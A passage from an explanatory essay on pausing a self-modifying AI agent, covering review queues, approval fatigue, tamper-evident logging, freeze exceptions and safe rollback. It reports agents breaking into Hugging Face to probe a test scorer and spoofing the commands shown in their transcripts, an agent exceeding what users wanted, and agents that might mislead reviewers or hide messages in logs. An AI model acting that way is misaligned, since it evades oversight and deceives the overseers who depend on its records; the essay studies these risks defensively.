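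The trial therefore needs a second copy of the agent, with its own memory, recorded orders and a dummy payment provider. When the trial ends, the supervisor saves the results and deletes the copy, so nothing the copy learned reaches the live agent. Oracle similarly suggests that administrators clone a production database, including its recorded queries, if they want to evaluate automatic indexing without modifying the original.

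Keeping the trial copy separate takes care. Razzhigaev and colleagues describe two failures from their benchmark runs with Ouroboros. In one, a reset gave a virtual machine a new address, but the agent kept the old one, so parallel runs could act on the wrong machine. In the other, test runs had access to the operator's home directory and could leave files on the real desktop. If the shop's trial copy kept the key to the real payment account, a test could send customers money.

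The stand-ins also have to reproduce the relevant failures. The double payment appears only if the dummy provider sometimes pays without confirming. If it always does both or neither, version 42 will pass every test. The agent's diagnosis didn't include payment without confirmation, so the staff have to add that case to the tests.

Queued proposals can affect live work even if they are never applied. If the agent that serves customers can read its old proposals, a proposal to retry after ten seconds can act as a memory and influence what the agent does. The operator can prevent this by having a separate process write the proposals and denying the serving process access to the queue.

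### The case for the mode, and the reading it requires

Supporters of suggest-only mode can argue that it keeps the benefit of self-change and removes the risk. The agent still finds faults and drafts repairs, and a bad proposal wastes only the time somebody spends rejecting it. In a small example of this view, Virginia Tech's *vertical pod autoscaler*, a guide to the Kubernetes add-on, rates the disruption risk as "None" for the Off mode and "High" for the mode that evicts Pods.

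The same guide tells readers to check memory recommendations carefully, because Kubernetes may kill a program that has too little memory. So the rating of "None" holds only until somebody applies a recommendation, and after that safety depends on how well that person checked it.

Hope gives some idea of how much checking could be needed. Its 1,522 reviewed attempts at self-editing in 161 days average about 9.5 a day. If a person needed 20 minutes to check each one, the work would take about three hours a day. Staff on a five-day week would have to check about 13 proposals per working day, which would take nearly four and a half hours. The 20 minutes is an assumption, and a careful reviewer might need longer for a code base this large.

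If a panel of models screened the shop's proposals first, as at Hope, people would have less to read. Hope's recent block rate was 63.5%, though Razzhigaev and colleagues do not say what period this covers. At that rate, about 3.5 of the shop's proposals would get through each day, and reading them would take a little over an hour.

Hope's earlier block rate was probably lower. The agent wrote about 1,022 of the 1,085 commits. If each came from one reviewed attempt, the panel blocked only about a third of all attempts, and a human reviewer would have had around two hours of reading a day. Commits and attempts may not match one to one, since an agent can revise a blocked edit and submit it again.

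A freeze may increase the number of proposals, because the agent keeps encountering faults that haven't been fixed. Hope's register of recurring failures lists 40 kinds of fault and 659 recurrences, an average of about 16 per kind. An agent that wrote a new proposal at every recurrence would soon fill the queue with near-duplicates. Grouping proposals by fault would let staff handle related proposals together.

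*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people cannot review code as fast as coding agents write it, so the queue grows and review becomes a rushed formality. It proposes letting agents do the reviewing instead. This argument has less force during a pause, because nobody has to clear the queue. If a proposal goes unread, the current version stays in service. If proposals expired after fourteen days, a queue that grew at Hope's rate would never hold more than about 130 of them. The danger is that staff may try to keep up by reading faster.

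### Approval out of habit

Permission prompts in Claude Code show how people behave when software repeatedly asks for their approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue". Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove that people have stopped reading the prompts.

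In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these figures to support its own product, an automatic reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no project to protect, and may have been less careful than a shop employee whose mistake would cost money. On the other hand, the dangerous commands were obvious. Version 42 looks like a sensible repair, so its fault would be harder to spot.

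A proposal is more like a plan than a single command, and people seem to examine plans more closely. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The higher rate is encouraging because it suggests that users read the plans. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rate does not measure how often they catch a harmful one.

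People also look for ways to avoid approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. At the shop, a tired manager might set the queue to accept every wording change, and later every change that passed its tests. The control panel would still show suggest-only mode, but the agent would be changing itself again. The supervisor should refuse standing approvals during the pause.

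An automatic reviewer could reduce the load by rejecting bad proposals before people see them, but it should not approve the rest. In tests, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The shop could also limit the agent to three proposals a day, which would leave time to read each one properly.

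### How suggestions influence the staff

A proposal can do harm even if nobody applies it. Version 42 attributes the failed refunds to the lack of a second attempt. If the staff read that explanation before they look for the cause of the double refunds, they may spend their time on slow responses and miss the refunds that people issued again by hand. The agent also chooses which faults to write about, so staff who work only from its queue may never look for the ones it has not noticed.

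Anthropic designed its automatic reviewer to resist this kind of influence. The reviewer, which is itself a model, sees the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to talk it into a bad decision. When the engineers included the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the reviewer did worse at catching actions that users had not authorised. They think this is partly because a longer record leaves more room for the agent's framing.

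People may not respond as a model does, but the shop can easily try the arrangement. A reviewer would first see the exact change and the results of tests that the agent did not choose. They would then write down what they think the change does before reading the agent's explanation. Similarly, the staff investigating the double refunds could leave the queue closed until they have their own theory.

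These precautions are based on the assumption that the agent is mistaken rather than deceptive. The gate built by Tayebati and colleagues is based on the same assumption, and they note that it does not protect against a change whose harm its measures cannot detect. If the staff suspect that the agent is writing proposals to mislead them, they should switch to observe-only mode.

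## The logging and analysis that should continue during a pause

In observe-only mode, the shop's agent no longer offers explanations of its own faults, so the staff depend on records and on tests they run themselves. The argument for continuing both has three premises:

1. A pause ends in a decision.
2. The decision needs evidence.
3. Some of that evidence disappears unless something records it at the time.

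The first premise is nearly true by definition, because a pause is reversible and somebody eventually has to resume self-change, roll the system back or halt it. A timer is a partial exception. If the shop freezes its agent for the Christmas rush and lets the freeze lapse on 2 January, whoever set the timer made the decision in advance. A short log is probably enough for a routine freeze like this.

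The second premise is easier to dispute, because staff can roll back to an older version without understanding the fault. At the shop, rolling back to version 40 would be a guess, because the double refunds began under version 41 or earlier, so version 40 may have the same fault. Guessing can still be sensible while customers are losing money, but the staff then need evidence that the rollback worked.

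The third premise holds for only part of the evidence. A month later, staff can still get every payment from the payment provider, every refund from the shop's ledger and every version of the code from the repository. But none of these records shows that the agent waited for the provider, received no reply and marked the refund as failed, which is how the double refunds began.

Running the same instruction again may not reproduce the event either. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from cyber-security agencies in five countries, warns that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical. The model's output is partly random, and the surrounding text or the outside world may have changed. An operator should therefore prioritize recording whatever nobody could fetch or recreate later.

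### What to record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends recording all of an agent's inputs and outputs, component by component, so that investigators can see which component contributed to a fault. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), which concerns benchmark tests, also recommends logging the steps between input and output, especially the model's written reasoning, because an intention often appears there before the model acts on it. It also recommends logging what the grader saw, the grading rules and the verdict. In a self-changing system, the reviewer of a proposal acts as the grader, so the log should include the evidence that the reviewer had.

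A pause adds events that an ordinary log may leave out.

| Record | Example at the shop | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and results | The agent requested a refund at 10:04:12 and had no reply after ten seconds | Whether the provider answered |
| Attempted and refused changes | The agent tried to save a note about resending refunds | What the freeze prevented, and on which apply path |
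| Proposals | Version 42 and its evidence | Whether the agent's diagnosis was right |
| Version fingerprints | The files of version 41 and the dated name of the model | Which version handled each order |
| Changes of state | The duty manager ordered suggest-only mode on Monday at 16:10 | Who ordered the pause, and which orders came before it |

The log should include refused changes, which are easy to omit because they have no effect. If the agent tries forty times to save the same note, for example, staff can see what it is likely to do when the freeze ends. A changed file with no matching request in the log would be more worrying, because it would mean that an unknown path for applying changes is open.

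One entry might look like this, with invented values:

```
Entry:            5013
Time:             Tuesday, 14:02:07 UTC
State:            suggest-only, ordered by duty manager (entry 4790)
Running version:  41, fingerprint 9c41e7
Component:        customer agent, order 1187
Attempted:        save to memory "Resend a refund if the
                  provider does not answer"
Result:           refused by supervisor
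Previous code:    b82f06
This code:        41da93
```

The last two lines make tampering visible, as the next part explains.

Full logs are large. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that they are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes them harder to search. Much of the repetition comes from sending the same instructions to the model with every call. Storing those instructions once and referring to them by fingerprint saves space without losing information.

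The log also has to last long enough. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) cites a Google no-logging provision under which logs last 72 hours. On that schedule, Thursday's records would be gone before the shop's staff ordered their freeze on Monday afternoon. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation is needed. The order that starts a pause could extend that period automatically.

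### Making a deleted entry visible

An agent with broad permissions may delete logs simply because somebody asks. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious insider tells an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The directorate's guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding every deletion request until a person approves it.

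A hash chain adds a way to detect tampering that gets past those controls. It uses a hash function H, which turns any text into a short code, much like a version's fingerprint. Each entry's code depends on its own content and on the code before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), record_i)

In a toy version small enough to check by hand, each record is a number and the chain starts from 0. H multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the record and keeps the last three digits.

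| Entry | Event | Record | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager orders suggest-only mode | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | Agent answers a customer | 450 | 170 |
| 3 | Supervisor refuses a memory write | 307 | 577 |
| 4 | Agent answers another customer | 86 | 973 |

If somebody deletes entry 3, entry 4 follows entry 2, whose code is 170. A checker calculates 31 × 170 + 86 = 5,356, which gives a code of 356. The log has 973, so something between entries 2 and 4 is missing or altered. A real hash function has far more possible codes, so nobody can feasibly find a different record that produces the same code.

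A person or program that controls the whole log can delete an entry and recalculate every later code. The supervisor should therefore send the latest code, perhaps every hour, to a place that neither the agent nor the log's administrator can edit. Without this copy, someone could also remove the newest entries and leave a shorter but consistent chain. Entries written since the last copy remain unprotected.

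A chain also preserves false entries. If the refund tool reports a payment that never happened, the code will still match. The staff can catch this only by comparing the log with another source, such as the provider's list of payments. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

### Who can read the log

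Investigators need the complete record, which at the shop includes customers' names and addresses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests redacting incident reports but being ready to share fuller logs with investigators. The shop can store customers' text separately and put only a hash of it in the log's hash chain, so that it can delete a customer's data without breaking the chain.

The agent should not be able to read the log, because entries that return to its prompt act as memory and so change the agent. It might also adapt to the investigation. If it learned that staff examine every refund marked "failed", it might start using "pending" instead, even without intending to deceive.

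Keeping the log in a store that the agent and its sub-agents cannot open prevents them from reading it directly. The agent can still see parts of the log if someone pastes an extract into a chat and asks it to explain the extract. Staff who want that explanation can ask a separate copy of the agent and delete the copy afterwards.

### The argument for writing nothing

Some would prefer a stricter rule that bars a stopped agent from writing to any system it can reach. The agent chooses the words in its log entries, so an entry can carry a message to a later version or a sub-agent that can read it. If staff use another model to analyse the log, an entry could also contain instructions that the model follows. A complete ban is also simple to check, since any write by the agent is a breach.

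Logging can continue under the ban because the agent doesn't have to do the recording. At the shop, all the agent's requests could pass through a gateway, a separate program that copies each request and its result into a log the agent can't access. After a halt, the supervisor can keep recording who tries to restart the system.

The gateway's log still contains the agent's words, so any model used to analyse it should have no power to act. The gateway also cannot record everything. A program that the agent runs inside its own container, a walled-off part of a computer, may change files there without making any outside request. Recording those changes requires another program on the host computer. The model provider may also withhold the agent's reasoning, and then the shop cannot log it.

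Outside recording is better than a diary kept by the agent, even though it leaves gaps, some of which a diary could fill. The staff would have only the agent's word that the diary was accurate, and they stopped the agent because they doubted its behaviour.

### Analysing a version that stays still

A freeze makes analysis easier because tests run on Tuesday and Friday apply to the same version. The supervisor can continue its health checks, such as testing whether the agent answers, counting the waiting refunds and comparing the agent's fingerprint with version 41's.

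Checking the quality of the work takes more care. The harness from Tayebati and colleagues scores the agent repeatedly during a session and tracks how the scores change. It flags a score more than 0.15 below the best so far. It also flags a stall, meaning ten scores without a gain of at least 0.02 while the best is still below 0.5. Tracking changes in the scores avoids raising an alarm merely because a long task starts slowly.

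In normal use, that harness posts a notice in a workspace where the agent can read it and write a new rule. An operator could run the same detector in observe-only mode by sending the notices to staff instead.

**Tests of the frozen version.** Staff can replay a fixed set of old orders on a separate copy of the agent. Tayebati and colleagues use a similar test to check whether rules that passed individually cause damage together. It replays every stored case with all the current rules in force, and fails if any case's score drops by 0.05 or more on any measure. During a freeze, a new failure points to chance, a changed model or a change that got past the freeze.

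The staff should count tests that crash, because rerunning them until they pass would inflate the score. Razzhigaev and colleagues describe how Ouroboros's benchmark software guards against this: it lists the planned run in advance and keeps skipped, timed-out and failed attempts in records that allow additions but no edits.

To compare proposals, the staff can also run versions 41 and 42 on the same past orders in separate copies. Running each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

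To find the cause of the double refunds, the staff can sort them by version, since each log entry names the running version, and look for the earliest. If they find some under version 38 but none under version 37, the changes between those versions are worth reading first. Version 37 could still have the fault, though. If the fault causes a double refund in one order in 500 and version 37 handled only 300 orders, there is a 55% chance that it would have produced none even with the fault.

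### A fall from 90% to 84%

The agent's results may get worse during the freeze. Version 41 has long settled 90% of orders without a correction by staff, but it settles only 84% of the 400 orders after the freeze begins. The staff want to know whether this could be bad luck. The standard error, which measures how much a success rate typically varies by chance, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 400) = 0.015.

The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so a fall of 6 points is four standard errors. The agent settled 336 orders instead of the expected 360. Chance alone would produce a fall this large in fewer than one in a thousand samples of 400, so the staff should look for a cause.

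The calculation assumes the 90% is well established. If it came from only 400 earlier orders, it would have its own random error, and the fall would be about 2.5 standard errors. The calculation also assumes that orders fail independently. A single outage at the payment provider could explain all 24 extra failures. The staff would notice this if they looked at when the failures happened.

The orders may also have become harder. If the agent settles 95% of simple orders and 70% of complaints, it will settle 90% overall when complaints make up 20% of the work. If complaints rise to 44%, the overall rate falls to 84% without any change in the agent.

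The staff can narrow down the cause by replaying the old orders on two copies, one made from the saved files of version 41 and the other from the live system, including its memory. If both copies still settle about 90%, the cause is probably in the new orders or the outside services. If only the live copy does worse, something has probably changed despite the freeze. If both do worse, the model's provider may have altered the model.

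### What investigators reconstructed from kept records

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much people can learn from retained records, and the limits of those records. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cyber-security test in July 2026. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

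The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also had 1.2 million entries from a software cache that the agents had used as a message board. These entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. By matching messages with the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators worked out that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also established that the board opened on 8 July, that an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and that an agent was running code on the company's servers by the afternoon of 11 July.

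METR concluded from the agents' reasoning and messages that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Their actions alone might have suggested that they wanted to steal answers to the test. An operator would need to know the agents' motive to decide what to fix.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. Most transcripts lacked some activity, partly because container resets had wiped it. After tracing 100 randomly chosen messages back to the actions that produced them, METR estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

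In at least 96 transcripts, agents had made the software run one command while the transcript showed another. One displayed command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, and it could not rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would not have exposed any of them, because the records were already false when the software wrote them.

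The choice of records also affected the findings. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. It later provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the board, including some from the first set. METR substantially expanded and revised its report after receiving more data. It could not have done so if OpenAI had kept only the transcripts that looked suspicious at first.

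### Who should do the analysis

A system under suspicion should not investigate itself. It may repeat the mistake that caused the fault, and if it is deceptive, it can leave things out. But logs are often too long for people to read in full, so staff will probably need some help from a model.

Many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so it delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The main model was not available. The agents doing the reading missed a large amount of data in one early chart and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description.

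The investigators found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have noticed. They also judged that they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI, so the practical question is how to check the AI's work.

At the shop, staff can count double refunds with an ordinary database query, which needs no model. For longer texts, they can use a model from another provider on a read-only copy of the log. That model may still miss the same faults as the agent, so staff should also read a random sample themselves. They could also add ten invented faults to the copy and count how many the model reports. If it finds only six, they should not be reassured when it reports no other faults.

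People can also be too close to the system. The employee who wrote the original refund tool knows it best but may be slow to blame it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full outside investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The shop would have to keep its records at least that long.

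### What to save before a halt

A halt can destroy evidence that a pause would preserve. When a process ends, the contents of its working memory disappear, including anything the agent has not yet sent through the gateway. If there is time, the supervisor should copy these items first:

- the text currently in front of the model, and any unfinished reply
- requests that have no answer yet, such as a payment in progress
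- the list of sub-agents and running jobs
- temporary files, which may disappear with the container

The files of version 41 can wait, because they will still be there after the halt.

Ideally, the supervisor suspends the processes, copies their memory and then ends them. Suspension prevents further steps during the copying but does not recall a payment request that the agent has already sent. If harm is continuing, the operator should stop the system immediately, even if its memory is lost. A thirty-second limit on copying, set in advance, would spare staff from making this decision during an emergency. Continuous logging matters more than the memory copy because it has already saved most of the evidence by the time anyone stops the system.

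A copy of working memory may contain the key to the shop's payment account. The staff should encrypt the copy and replace the key. If they later share the records, they should remove any other secrets and have somebody check the result. Razzhigaev and colleagues similarly use an independent check for leftover secrets in their published benchmark records.

The operator should also keep the suspect version in runnable form. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and restricted research access to it. This reduced the risk of further harm, but METR could not question the model or test its behaviour. The shop can keep version 41 on an isolated computer with a dummy payment provider, as long as its model remains available.

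### The logging duty in European law

Some operators will also have a legal duty to make logging possible. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events "over the lifetime of the system". A pause is part of that lifetime, so an operator should not treat it as a break from the duty.

The duty does not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the EU postponed the original date of 2 August 2026. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products under EU safety law. An agent that handles orders and small refunds probably falls outside both groups, but one that screens the shop's job applicants could fall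 within the first.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A self-changing system could make such a change itself, so its operator has good reason to log every applied change and the resulting version.

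Article 12 lists minimum log contents, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results, only for certain biometric systems. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act does not specify which data to record for other systems. Article 12 also doesn't mention refused changes or hash chains, so a log could satisfy it and still be of little use in a pause.

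The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set the new dates, also affects high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply. With some exceptions, including systems for public authorities, these come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. The provision does not distinguish between changes made by people and changes made by the system. An agent that redesigned itself in 2028 might therefore bring its operator under the Act, and the operator would need a record of the changes to know whether that had happened.

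## The changes that must stay possible during a freeze

Staff can still change the agent by hand during a freeze, but an employee who tidies up the refund tool on Tuesday spoils the evidence as thoroughly as the agent would. An operator may therefore ban all changes until the pause ends. But if the shop's staff know by Wednesday why customers are receiving two refunds, and have a patch, the ban stops them from applying it. They can only leave the faulty version 41 in service or lift the pause, which also lets the agent apply version 42 and anything else in the queue.

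A ban on all changes preserves the evidence, but it suits a stored copy better than a live service. The staff can keep an untouched copy of version 41 for study and repair the one that is handling customers' money. To repair it, they need exceptions to the ban, each letting a particular person make one change while everything else stays frozen.

### What release freezes allow

Software companies already write exceptions into their release freezes. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, gives Google's model policy for an imaginary online game. The service has a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly, and the error budget is whatever the target leaves over:

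error budget = 1 − 0.999 = 0.001

If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, it is allowed to fail 1,000 of them. If it has exceeded that budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the service meets its target again. The team can still release security fixes and fixes for P0 issues, which are bugs so serious that everybody drops other work. If people disagree about what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides.

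Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* instead exempts urgent security fixes and bug fixes that address a cause of the extra errors. This suits the shop better than a test of seriousness, because the double refunds are the reason for the freeze, and fixing them should be allowed without an argument about how serious the bug is.

Neither list names rollback, although Google's advice in the same collection is to "roll back first and diagnose afterward". Engineers can presumably work out what the policy means, but a supervisor is a program that blocks any change not on its list, so the operator should list rollback by name.

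The length of a freeze also affects how many exceptions it needs. Google Cloud (2018) points out that one bad outage could use up a month's budget in a day and freeze releases for a month, which "may not be acceptable" in practice. Its fallback is to slow releases sharply so that engineers have time to fix the causes. It also summarises one Google team's narrower trigger, under which reliability engineers block releases when the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the root cause.

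These freezes apply to people, who decide for themselves what counts as a P0. If the shop's agent could make that decision, it could exempt version 42 from the freeze by labelling it an urgent payment fix.

### Who may make which change

| Exception | Who may make it at the shop | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Step to a safe condition | Anyone on duty, or the supervisor automatically | It may only take powers away from the agent |
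| Withdrawing a credential | The duty manager | Issuing a new one needs a second person |
| Repair of a security hole, or of the fault behind the freeze | An engineer, once a colleague has checked the exact edit | One fault, with the usual tests |
| Completing or undoing a half-made change | An engineer and somebody who knows the ledger | Only the change that was under way when the pause began |
| Rollback | The duty manager | Only to a version that the supervisor's rules allow |

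The agent may draft a repair in suggest-only mode, but it makes none of these changes itself. The freeze also has to cover the agent's own rescue code, and the power to roll back has to stay with the supervisor. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that, when Ouroboros's working files had almost all disappeared, a rescue mechanism already in the agent went off before the operator's reset. At the shop, a routine like that could put version 41 back while the staff were trying to restore version 40.

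**Steps to a safe condition** at the shop are switching off the refund tool and sending refund requests to staff. Anyone may take these steps, because a mistake only delays some refunds. The supervisor could also take them without waiting for a person, for example if the provider's list shows two payments for one order.

**Withdrawing credentials.** If someone steals the key to the shop's payment account, the shop has to cancel it, whatever version of the system is running. Google engineers Joyner, McCune and colleagues warn in the chapter *Design for Recovery* that the power to cancel credentials can also lock out the people trying to fix the system. An attacker who gains control of the list of cancelled credentials could cancel every credential. One safeguard they describe is for each server to refuse any list that cancels its own credentials, which limits the attacker to disabling at most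 half of the servers.

They also warn against accepting every credential when the service that checks for cancelled ones is down, because the stolen key would then work again. Servers can instead keep a local copy of the latest list of cancelled credentials. The shop has a smaller version of the lockout problem. If the agent uses one key both to send payments and to look them up, then once that key is cancelled, nobody can use the agent to check whether a pending refund went out. With two keys, the duty manager can cancel only the one that sends money.

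An urgent security repair can do a lot of harm. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for other websites, were changing how its network reads web requests to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw in React Server Components, which many sites use. Cloudflare reports that the work caused an outage of about 25 minutes for customers who accounted for roughly 28% of its web traffic. According to Cyber Daily, the engineers had also switched off an internal testing tool. That change went to the whole network at once and triggered a bug in older software.

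So the damage came from a side change that the engineers made for the repair. An exception for a security hole should cover one edit, and any other necessary change should need its own permission. The exception should lift only the freeze, so the repair still needs tests, and if the agent runs on several servers, staff should install the repair on one first.

### A ledger converted for version 42

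Suppose the deployment of version 42 had already begun when the duty manager ordered the pause. Version 41 stores one status for each refund, "paid" or "failed". Version 42 stores a list of attempts so it can count retries. The deployment program converts the ledger and then installs the code, and the pause falls between the two steps. The ledger is now in version 42's format, but the code is still version 41.

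Amazon Web Services' *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* identifies this kind of mismatch as the most common reason the company's engineers cannot roll back. The new version writes data in a form that the old one cannot read. The shop's staff can hold the system where it is, move it forward or roll it back.

| Choice | What happens | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Version 41 finds no status in the converted records. It stops with an error, or it treats paid refunds as unpaid and somebody pays them again | For a short time, with the refund tool off |
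| Go forward | Version 42 reads the ledger correctly but may pay customers twice | When the staff trust the new version |
| Go back | The staff convert the ledger to its old form, and version 41 carries on | When the new version has not written anything yet |

Holding sounds like the cautious choice, and here it is probably the worst one if the refund tool stays on. To see whether going back is safe, let f be the conversion to the new form and g the conversion to the old one. The staff lose nothing if

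g(f(x)) = x for every record x.

This can hold until version 42 first runs, because until then each converted list contains exactly one attempt. Once version 42 runs, it may write a list with two successful payments. No old record converts to such a list, and g has to shrink it to "paid", which hides the double refund. From then on, the staff should save the new ledger before they convert it back.

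Restoring last night's backup would be quicker than converting, but it would delete today's refunds from the ledger, so they would look unpaid to the agent.

AWS engineers avoid the problem by splitting such a change in two. They first install a version that can read both forms but still writes the old one. Once every server has it, they install a version that writes the new form. They can undo either step by itself but not both, because the original code cannot read records in the new form, so they usually wait a few days between the steps. If the shop required this of every proposal that changes stored data, the running code could still read the ledger whenever a pause came. The staff can also apply the idea late by patching version 41 to read both forms, although they would have to write and test the patch with refunds switched off.

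The system must keep the code that reads the old format until every old record has been rewritten. A self-changing system might delete this as dead code. Ouroboros's written principles, for example, require a justification for every module, and code for reading a format that nothing writes any more looks hard to justify.

### The rollback at Knight Capital

Reverting to earlier code can fail even if staff restore it exactly. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012, partly because of such a failure, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

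Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

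When the market opened, flagged orders started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept sending new orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades. Before the opening, Knight's software had sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

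While the router was still trading, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Flagged orders kept arriving and now started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found that this "worsened the problem" but did not work out how much of the loss came after the removal.

The staff had reverted the code, but the flag kept its new meaning. This is the same mismatch as between version 41 and a converted ledger. The older code had seemed sound for years because no order had carried the flag.

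People wrote and installed all of this code, so the case is not evidence about self-changing systems. But a system that edits itself several times a day can leave many unused functions behind, and Joyner and colleagues warn that recovery can suddenly activate dormant code. Willison (2022) quotes a related point from a paper on Amazon's DynamoDB database, that the state after a rollback may differ from the state before the upgrade. The DynamoDB team therefore deliberately rolls back new software during testing.

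Knight's staff might have limited the loss by disconnecting the router before they tried to repair it. The SEC (2013) criticised the firm for lacking clear guidance on when to do so, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the case. At the shop, somebody should switch off the refund tool before anyone discusses which version to restore. If the rollback then goes wrong, customers will wait longer for their refunds, but the agent won't pay anyone twice.

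### Which version to hold

An operator can freeze the system at the version that is running or at the last one known to be good. If a check catches a bad change before it takes effect, these are the same version. Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, an account of the company's repairs after its outages, describes this case. If the network receives a configuration it cannot read, it keeps using the last good one. If that is missing, it either runs without the affected feature or stops.

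The choice is harder when a bad change has been in use for a while. Joyner and colleagues recommend rolling back suspect changes first, because many production problems are self-inflicted and customers should not have to wait for a diagnosis. But the running version matches the current data, staff know at least some of its faults, and replacing it may remove the behaviour they want to study.

Whether to go back to an earlier version depends largely on whether the staff know which change introduced the fault. If double refunds had begun an hour after version 41 went live, and version 40 had run for a month without any, the staff would have good reason to go back to version 40. But the shop has no version it knows to be good, so it should stay on version 41 and keep the refund tool off until the patch is ready.

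When a system changes itself quickly, it is hard to establish a "known good" version. At nearly seven commits a day, each version of Hope lasted about three and a half hours on average. AWS waits days before relying on a change, and by that standard Hope hardly ever had a version old enough to trust. If a fault took a week to appear, restoring the version before it would undo about 47 commits, a much larger change than the one that caused the fault. An operator could pick one version a week, test it thoroughly and keep it ready to run with current data.

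The saved version has to include more than code. AWS's *Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends keeping every version of an agent's prompts, tool permissions and decision boundaries, so that a team can return to an earlier one within minutes. Memory should be saved too. If version 41 saved a note to resend failed refunds, version 40 would still read that note after a rollback. But restoring the old memory would also lose the delivery addresses that customers gave last week. The staff could instead set aside the notes written since version 40, check them and restore the harmless ones.

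### An approved version with a known hole

Ouroboros's written principles exempt a recovery operation from review if it restores a state that has already passed review. This makes sense because the reviewing models have already read the code, another review would take time, and a panel with the power to refuse could block the operator's rollback.

Suppose version 38 let customers claim refunds on other people's orders by typing in the order number, and version 39 fixed this. The panel had approved version 38 because nobody had noticed the problem. Under Ouroboros's rule, the shop could restore version 38 without review, and anyone who remembered the trick could use it again. The old approval doesn't account for what people have learned since.

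A ban on rollback would solve this but create a worse problem. MITRE's *Firmware Rollback Protections*, which covers software built into devices, recommends barring older versions once a new one is confirmed to work. Under that rule, an agent that rewrites itself every few hours could not be restored to an earlier version if a fault appeared a day later.

Joyner and colleagues describe two lighter controls, which the shop could add to Ouroboros's rule. One is a list of versions known to be bad. The other is a security number, which developers raise only when they fix an important hole. The supervisor would restore version r without a new review only if

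r has passed review, r ∉ D, and s(r) ≥ m,

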